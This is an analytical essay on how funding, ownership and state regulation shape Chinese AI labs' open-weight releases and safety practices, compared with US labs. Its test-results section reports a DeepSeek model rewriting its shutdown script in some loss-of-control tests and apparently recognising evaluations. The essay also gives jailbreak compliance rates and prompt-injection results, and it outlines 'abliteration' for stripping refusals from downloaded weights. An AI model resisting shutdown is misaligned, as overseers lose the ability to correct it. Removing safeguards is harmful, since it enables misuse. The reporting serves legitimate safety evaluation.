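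Smaller deals suggest the arrangement can work. Moonshot has signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud platforms, and the Chinese IT company Chinasoft International has announced that it shares Kimi revenue with Moonshot, according to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*. More than ten companies now offer K3. Several, including Together AI and DigitalOcean, run it on their own machines and pay for the computing.

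The contracts also expose Moonshot to US law. Interconnected cited Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubted whether courts would let the government ban the use of freely downloaded weights, because a download might count as protected "information". The government could more easily block a contract that sends money to Moonshot. This is a real possibility because the US has accused Moonshot of copying from Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot denies that K3 owes its performance to distillation, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026).

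K3's licence is some evidence against the idea that cloud shareholders push labs to give models away. Alibaba and Tencent own shares in Moonshot, but their revenue is far above the licence's threshold, and the licence doesn't exempt shareholders. Unless they have private agreements, they need Moonshot's permission to sell K3, just as Amazon does. They can still rent plain servers to companies that run K3 internally, so they gain something from the release, but less than they would under an MIT licence.

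The licence fits better with a lab preparing to show public investors how it will make money. Dina (2026), in *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise*, noted in July that open-weight AI was proving a hard way to make money. But there is no public evidence that any investor asked for the new terms, and Moonshot's managers could have wanted them just as much.

### Other reasons to publish

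The most popular alternative explanation for why labs release weights is a shortage of chips. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* argued that publishing weights "unlocks" computing capacity that other companies have already built. This explanation fits Moonshot, which ran out of capacity within three days, and Alibaba, which has far more servers than the independent labs and is the most willing of the five developers to keep its best models closed.

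A lab that publishes its weights to everyone probably wants something besides extra capacity. Moonshot could have gained the same capacity by licensing K3 privately to ten hosts, with no risk that a stranger would run the model without paying.

One such benefit is attention and trust abroad. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and it attracted so little interest that the company decided to release the weights of later ones, according to Interconnected. American programmers then began using Kimi because it was cheap and good at coding. Some customers also refuse to send sensitive data to a Chinese company but will run a Chinese model on their own servers. Webster says openness also helps Chinese startups attract investment and staff. If so, funding and openness affect each other, because a lab may release weights to raise money.

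Another explanation is that labs behind the leaders have less to lose by releasing their weights. Few people would pay a high price for the fifth-best model, so its developer may as well give it away and gain users. If so, labs should become less open as they catch up. Moonshot's K3 came within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the index compiled by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Moonshot released it later and on stricter terms than K2, which fits this explanation. But Moonshot still published the weights, as did Zhipu when GLM-5.2 led the open models, and the explanation accounts less well for those decisions.

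These explanations overlap, and 16 releases by five developers are too few to separate them. I would read the evidence differently if a lab with plenty of chips and paying customers released the weights of its best model under an MIT licence, or if a poorly funded lab withheld the weights of its best model.

### What Beijing wants

Officials have publicly supported open models. Two days after K3's launch, the Beijing government promoted the model on the city's website in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). In *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (2026), the state media outlet People's Daily Online welcomed the talks with US cloud companies about hosting the model. In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness".

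Webster warns against reading too much into that line. The phrase dates from China's 2017 AI plan, before modern language models existed, and Xi's next point was about security and control. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, similarly thought the speech could lead to stronger controls on releasing open models and distributing their weights.

That summer, the commerce ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open ones, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times and based on unnamed sources. One source said officials had also raised the possibility of restricting who can fund AI startups. In May, legal experts at a Chinese roundtable had proposed a tiered system in which developers would file a notice for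 basic open-source tools, undergo a security review for more advanced ones, and keep the most sensitive models unpublished or inside China.

The draft rules that came out on 16 October were much milder. They would add 23 AI technologies to China's export control list, banning exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restricting exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities. But open-source releases would get nearly automatic licences, a commerce ministry spokesperson told Xinhua, and the rules would not cover technology that developers had already made public. They also would not cover access through an API or app. In answers published by Ifeng, the ministry said it had consulted leading companies beforehand.

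Since 16 October, exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies while the rules are being finalised (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). An account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had both completed registration by 22 October and that companies could continue selling as usual (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026).

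Beijing favours open releases for now, but it gets advance notice of some of them and has a licensing system it could tighten. Webster thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to change its mind than fear of dissidents, who would need expensive hardware to run the best models and would be easy to trace.

This policy makes state shareholders less important. Zhipu, which has many state investors, has released open weights, but so did DeepSeek when it had none and Moonshot before China Mobile invested. Beijing can use regulation to encourage or stop a release by any of them. State investors may still favor open weights to support Chinese chips, but these releases do not show that state money makes a lab more open.

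### The gap in money with US labs

The leading US labs have far more money. Anthropic's revenue was US$17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about 290 times MiniMax's average quarterly revenue in the first half of the year. Anthropic also disclosed about US$895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

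OpenAI reportedly took in US$10 billion in the same quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of US$10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its adjusted costs were therefore about US$21 billion. DeepSeek raised CNY156.5 billion (about US$23 billion) in its two rounds, which would cover a little over three months of those costs.

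This gap helps explain why the best US models are closed. Anthropic and OpenAI earn billions of dollars from customers and have enough computing power to serve most of them, so publishing their best weights would put that revenue at risk. Moonshot earned very little by comparison before K3, and after the launch it could not serve everyone who wanted to pay. It therefore risked less revenue by releasing its weights and stood to gain more from other companies running the model on their servers.

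But a shortage of money cannot fully explain why labs release their weights. DeepSeek published its weights at a time when Liang said money was not its problem, and it has prepared to publish more since becoming one of the best-funded private companies in China. It still lacks advanced chips, though, so a shortage of computing power could be part of the reason.

American companies also release open-weight models. Meta did much to popularise open-weight language models when it released Llama in 2023, and it could pay for the work from its advertising profits. OpenAI and Google publish open-weight models too, though they keep their most capable systems closed. Google, like Alibaba, has a cloud business, a profitable parent company and a mixture of open and closed models. That similarity across two very different political systems suggests that a developer's business affects its release decisions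 at least as much as its nationality does.

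## How funding affects safety work, compared with US labs

Chinese AI policy uses "safety" to mean both keeping illegal or politically sensitive content out of a chatbot's answers and preventing severe harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or an AI system that people can no longer control. China strictly enforces content control by law, so labs have to pay for it whoever their investors are. They have much more choice over spending on severe risks, so any effect of funding should show up in that spending.

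### What the rules require

A company has to test a chatbot and register it with the internet regulator before offering it to the Chinese public. The national standard for these tests calls for at least 2,000 questions on topics such as subversion, discrimination and privacy. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should not answer. The Beijing organisation Concordia AI noted in *AI Safety in China #21* that China's first national standards on AI security focused on current harms like these rather than the emerging risks of the most advanced models.

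Officials have since paid more attention to severe risks. In late 2025 CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, acknowledged that people might lose control of AI but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #24*). In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety tests (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #26*). The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 followed that September and explicitly covers loss of control (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

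The framework is a policy document, though, and CAICT's tests are voluntary. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a scheme in which companies register their models for assessment and receive certificates. No Chinese rule now in force appears to require a lab to test for severe risks before publishing a model's weights.

### What investors have reason to want

Investors mostly share an interest in content control. A chatbot that breaks content rules can lose access to the Chinese market, which would hurt venture funds and city governments alike. Alibaba and Tencent also put other labs' models in their own products, so they would be responsible for some of the output.

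Severe risks are different because most of the damage would fall on people who own no shares in the lab. For example, a hypothetical lab worth US$8 billion might have a new model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that does US$100 billion of damage. The expected damage is US$100 million, but shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is only US$8 million. If the lab could remove the risk with US$20 million of testing, society would gain a net US$80 million, but the shareholders would lose a net US$12 million.

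Different investors would bear different amounts of the remaining damage. The central government would have to deal with any disaster in China, so a national fund has more reason to pay for the tests than a venture fund that hopes to sell its shares after the listing. A city fund is closer to the venture fund, because most of the damage would fall outside the city. A platform company might fear that one lab's accident would bring strict rules for its own models, and it might also welcome a delay to a competitor's launch. Public shareholders have about as little reason to pay as the venture fund does.

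No public record appears to show an investor asking a Chinese lab for safety measures against severe risks, though confidential contracts could contain such requests. But if investors often made safety a condition of large funding rounds, some sign of it would probably have appeared in the prospectuses of Zhipu and MiniMax or in the many leaks about DeepSeek's funding.

An investor's involvement can also work badly, as one US case shows. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint board to review the safety of releases, but Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval.

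### Promises and what followed

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. MiniMax joined later. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025 that defined what level of severe risk it considered intolerable and explained how it would stay below that level. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or release a model.

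Zhipu had still not published the framework it had promised more than a year after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June 2026. Zhipu had state investors throughout that period and listed on the stock market during it. Neither led it to publish the framework, which would have cost little compared with training a model.

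Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed domestic commitments in December 2024 organised by an industry alliance linked to CAICT. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them and be more open about what the models can do. The commitments had no deadlines or penalties, and for most of the next two years the companies published little that outsiders could use to check compliance.

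SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found safety test results for only 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models, about 1%, had results available by launch. DeepSeek, for example, released R1's weights in January 2025 and published safety results eight months later, with a paper in *Nature*.

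The 3.6% figure probably makes the labs look worse than they are. The 857 releases must include many small or specialised models, which nobody expects to have a separate weapons test. The labs may also have run tests that they kept private, but customers can't rely on those when choosing a model.

### A change in the autumn of 2026

Within about three months of the end of that count, six of the seven developers in this comparison had taken new steps on severe risks.

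- Zhipu carried out security reviews of GLM-5.3 and then released the weights in stages, according to Thorbecke.
- ByteDance's Seed announced a department for alignment and preparedness in October. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind at a Chinese frontier lab.
- Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
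- Tencent published an 81-page system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for its Hy4 model. It was the first major Chinese AI company to include outside tests of severe risks in one.
- Alibaba added safeguards to its new flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed.
- DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to test V4 Pro.

Tencent also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data, according to *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026). Tencent gives up more by doing this than by publishing a document, because the same material helps a model find and fix flaws in its users' own software.

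MiniMax is missing from Thorbecke's list, and its record on severe risks is probably the thinnest of the seven.

### Grades from an outside panel

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, with scores from 0 to 4.3. The experts mostly used public documents and a survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Zhipu completed the survey but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond.

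| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
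| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Zhipu and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms, which includes standard safety benchmarks, watermarking and privacy. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities. This is what one would expect if the labs mainly do what Chinese law requires. The experts similarly wrote that the Chinese companies' grades largely reflected regulation rather than the companies' own leadership. They called Zhipu's and Alibaba's reliance on government guidance for extreme risks "complete passivity".

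The index measures how much a company discloses as well as how careful it is. Some indicators, such as published whistleblowing policies and reports to a G7 process, suit Western companies better. But changing the indicators would probably not close the gap between 0.88 and 2.66.

The institute gathered its evidence before the new steps of the autumn, so DeepSeek's F applies to the period when High-Flyer funded the lab. DeepSeek's grade had fallen from a D in the previous edition and was the worst of the three Chinese companies, although the lab had no outside shareholders to satisfy.

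### What the tests found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests Chinese models directly. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. The American models in the comparison complied with 8%.

Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did better than that in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, with or without a jailbreak. It also resisted all the public attacks that hide instructions in emails and documents to take over an AI agent. But it refused none of ten practical tasks in building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. It also answered sensitive biology questions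 more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models.

CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with external filters switched on, but tested GLM-5.2 without any filters Zhipu may add to its own service, so the comparison is partly between different kinds of product. This is still a reasonable way to test an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can run it without those filters.

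CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), then tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score for building exploits against 41 flaws in a browser engine | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws where the model gained full control of running code | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
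| Average progress in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The attack would take an expert about 20 hours, but the simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

The institutes published these findings on 23 July, and Moonshot released the weights on schedule four days later. The release was defensible because K3 was far less dangerous than the best closed models. But Moonshot is not known to have published a threshold for dangerous abilities, so outsiders cannot tell what result would have made it delay the release.

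The newest test is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published on 26 November 2026. Concordia AI tested the model through an API for hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control, and found that its dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. V4 Pro could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

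V4 Pro's safeguards were weaker. When the testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's answers, its safety scores dropped by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. In one set of tests for loss of control, the model rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases, or 12% with extra guardrails. Both figures should be treated with caution because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested.

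DeepSeek paid for the assessment. Concordia AI says the two agreed on the fee in advance and that DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings. An evaluator may still want to keep a famous customer, but a company would not choose to advertise the shutdown result, which makes the report more believable.

Concordia AI also monitors models from many developers. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reported that, in its 2025 results, only Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT families consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for their safeguards. By May 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. In China, this difference may be partly because protection against misuse is closer to the filtering that labs already do for the regulator.

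### What changes when the weights are public

A company that runs its own model trains it to refuse some requests, filters its inputs and outputs, watches for suspicious accounts, and can change or withdraw the model when something goes wrong. When users download a model, only the refusal training remains in their copy. They can remove that too, by training the model a little more or by "abliteration", which finds the pattern of internal activity linked to refusing and suppresses it. UK AISI points out that the developer loses its other options permanently, because copies can run on private machines that nobody monitors.

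In the DeepSeek assessment, external guardrails raised V4 Pro's scores under attack by between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain for biological risks. Whoever downloads the model chooses whether to add similar guardrails, and someone who wants help with a pathogen will leave them out.

A lab that publishes weights has to do its safety work before the release. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, as Tencent did with some cybersecurity material, or weaken a particular ability, as Moonshot did. A determined user with the right data could train some of the ability back in, but this takes skill and money. A staged release also gives the lab time to find problems while it can still stop the release.

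These measures can drive away customers, because good programming tools need many of the same abilities as hacking tools. Investors who want revenue might resist these measures more than they would an extra filter on the lab's own service.

Open weights also help safety research. UK AISI's researchers need them for some of their work, and CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without asking Zhipu. The best open models are too large for most people to run at home, which prevents casual misuse but not misuse by a criminal group that can rent servers.

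The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* argues that open models are now only months behind closed ones in ability but much further behind in safety. CAISI's results broadly support this for GLM-5.2, which matched the overall ability of a closed American model released about six months earlier. That delay gives some protection because defenders can use the stronger closed models to fix flaws before an open model can exploit them.

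### Do labs with different backers behave differently?

The table compares the labs' funding with their public record on severe risks by early December 2026.

| Lab | Main funding | Grade, July 2026 | Notable record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhipu | State funds, then a listing | D- | Missed its Seoul deadline; later staged a release |
| MiniMax | Platform companies, then a listing | Not graded | Joined the Seoul commitments; little published since |
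| Moonshot | Platform companies and venture funds | Not graded | Reduced a model's hacking abilities |
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer until June 2026, then outsiders | F | Commissioned an outside test |
| Alibaba | Parent company | D- | Added safeguards; kept its strongest model closed |
| Tencent | Parent company | Not graded | Published outside tests; limited training data |
| ByteDance | Parent company | Not graded | Set up a safety department |

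Zhipu had the most public money of the independent labs, while Alibaba funds Qwen from its own budget, but their scores differ by 0.01. Zhipu and MiniMax listed a day apart, but only Zhipu is among the labs that took new steps in the autumn.

The labs owned by large companies may have a small advantage in safety work. Tencent published the most complete safety report, and ByteDance created a permanent department. Large companies can pay for such work without convincing an outside investor, and they have other businesses to protect from a scandal. But neither company was in the graded group, and their record covers only a few months.

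DeepSeek can be compared before and after it took outside money in June. Concordia AI tested V4 Pro 0813 against its predecessor, V4 Pro 0424, and found that safety had improved substantially. The version numbers appear to be dates, which would put the older version in April, before the funding round, and the newer one in August, after it. DeepSeek also commissioned the test after the round.

The new investors probably did not cause the change, since they have almost no votes and none is known to have asked for it. DeepSeek also had other reasons to act, as it was preparing for a listing, it wanted foreign users, and Beijing had just published the new framework. Most importantly, labs with very different funding changed their behaviour in the same few months, which suggests a common cause.

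Evidence from seven developers can only rule out strong claims, such as that state money guarantees caution or that a stock market listing prevents safety work. It can't establish how funding affects safety work, because the developers also differ in many other ways.

Much of China's research on severe risks also happens outside these companies. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, and the research groups are concentrated at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). A study of lab investors would therefore not cover most of the funding for that work.

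### Who can put safety above returns?

Two leading US labs have bodies that are supposed to limit investors' influence over safety decisions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees who own no shares in the company and have the right to elect a majority of its board. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation owned about 26% of the business after the reorganisation of October 2025, about the same share as Microsoft. Unlike Microsoft, the foundation can appoint and remove the directors, and its safety committee can halt a release.

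The largest investors in Anthropic and DeepSeek have limited voting power. Court documents from 2025 showed that Google owned about 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights or board seat. Tencent is in a similar position at DeepSeek. At Anthropic, much of the power that investors gave up went to trustees with no financial stake, while at DeepSeek it went to Liang Wenfeng, who also owns most of the company.

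No Chinese lab is publicly known to have a body like the trust or the foundation. The Future of Life Institute found no clear governance structure for safety at Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek. ByteDance's new department could become influential, but nothing published suggests it can stop a release against management's wishes.

A founder can personally choose to put safety above returns. Liang and MiniMax's Yan Junjie could each cancel a dangerous model more easily than most American chief executives could, but neither has a formal duty to do so.

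US labs' governance structures have also worked less well than their designs suggest. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman and did so in November 2023, but it took him back within five days, after investors pressed for his return and almost all the staff threatened to leave.

Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with a weaker policy that no longer commits it to pause on its own. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead. This may be right, but the argument holds whenever a competitor is close, which is when the promise was meant to apply. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust did not publicly oppose the change.

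According to the institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. The institute's experts said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They also criticised OpenAI because its leaders can override its internal safety advisers.

Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI, the labs with special governance structures, have the two highest grades. This is partly circular, because governance is one of the graded categories, but both labs also do well on risk assessment. Google DeepMind comes close to OpenAI without a comparable outside body, so such a structure doesn't seem necessary for a middling grade. Elon Musk's xAI, a US lab under a dominant founder, scored below Zhipu and Alibaba.

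### Does state capital make labs more careful?

State funding may encourage caution because a government, unlike a private investor, cannot sell its shares and walk away from an epidemic or a failed power grid. Thorbecke adds that Beijing is preoccupied with control and has little reason to tolerate autonomous machines that might threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. Officials who manage state funds also fear blame for losing public money, which gives them reason to avoid backing a lab that could cause a national scandal.

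But the officials who hold the shares are often not the ones who would deal with a disaster. Zhipu's government investors are mostly cities and districts that want offices, taxes and a profitable exit. They are not known to have asked the company to do anything about severe risks, and Zhipu missed its Seoul summit deadline for publishing a safety framework despite having these investors. Fear of blame may also make officials more careful about financial losses and public embarrassment than about rare catastrophes.

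The opposite claim is that state capital makes labs race. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes the release of open weights as a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent. State funds paid for much of Zhipu's growth before its listing, which let it train larger models sooner. Beijing also rejects a general slowdown. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) reports that when American AI leaders called for one in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering".

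The committee has its own reasons to emphasise the threat from China, and its theory does not fit DeepSeek well, because DeepSeek published R1 before it had any state shareholder. Commercial competition is enough to explain much of the racing. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote in September that if he slowed down his work, other companies would build the same models anyway. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, quotes him as saying he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". US labs, which are privately funded, are racing too.

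The state's influence may also change direction over time. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that Chinese policy moves between control and growth, depending on how strong the leadership thinks China's technology and economy are. If so, the same state shareholder might want speed when Chinese labs are behind and restraint once they have caught up. The new framework fits this pattern, since it came out when Chinese models were closer to the best American ones than they had been for years.

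### A regulator needs no shares

The Chinese state influences safety mainly as a regulator, and regulation works equally well on a lab with no public investors. In July 2026, officials discussed limits on funding AI start-ups, which would let the government influence a lab's funding without investing in it. In the same talks, they considered making the theft or leak of Chinese model technology an offence under the National Security Law, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026).

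The US government has similar power. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 model within days of release. The department owned no part of Anthropic and did not need to consult the trust.

This makes it hard to detect what state shareholders add. If Beijing required tests for biological risks next year, Zhipu and Moonshot would both run them, but not because of Zhipu's state investors. Better evidence of state investors' influence would be a lab with many of them doing expensive safety work that no rule required, while labs without them did not. Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 doesn't fit this pattern, because Tencent, whose lab has no state fund behind it, went further with Hy4.
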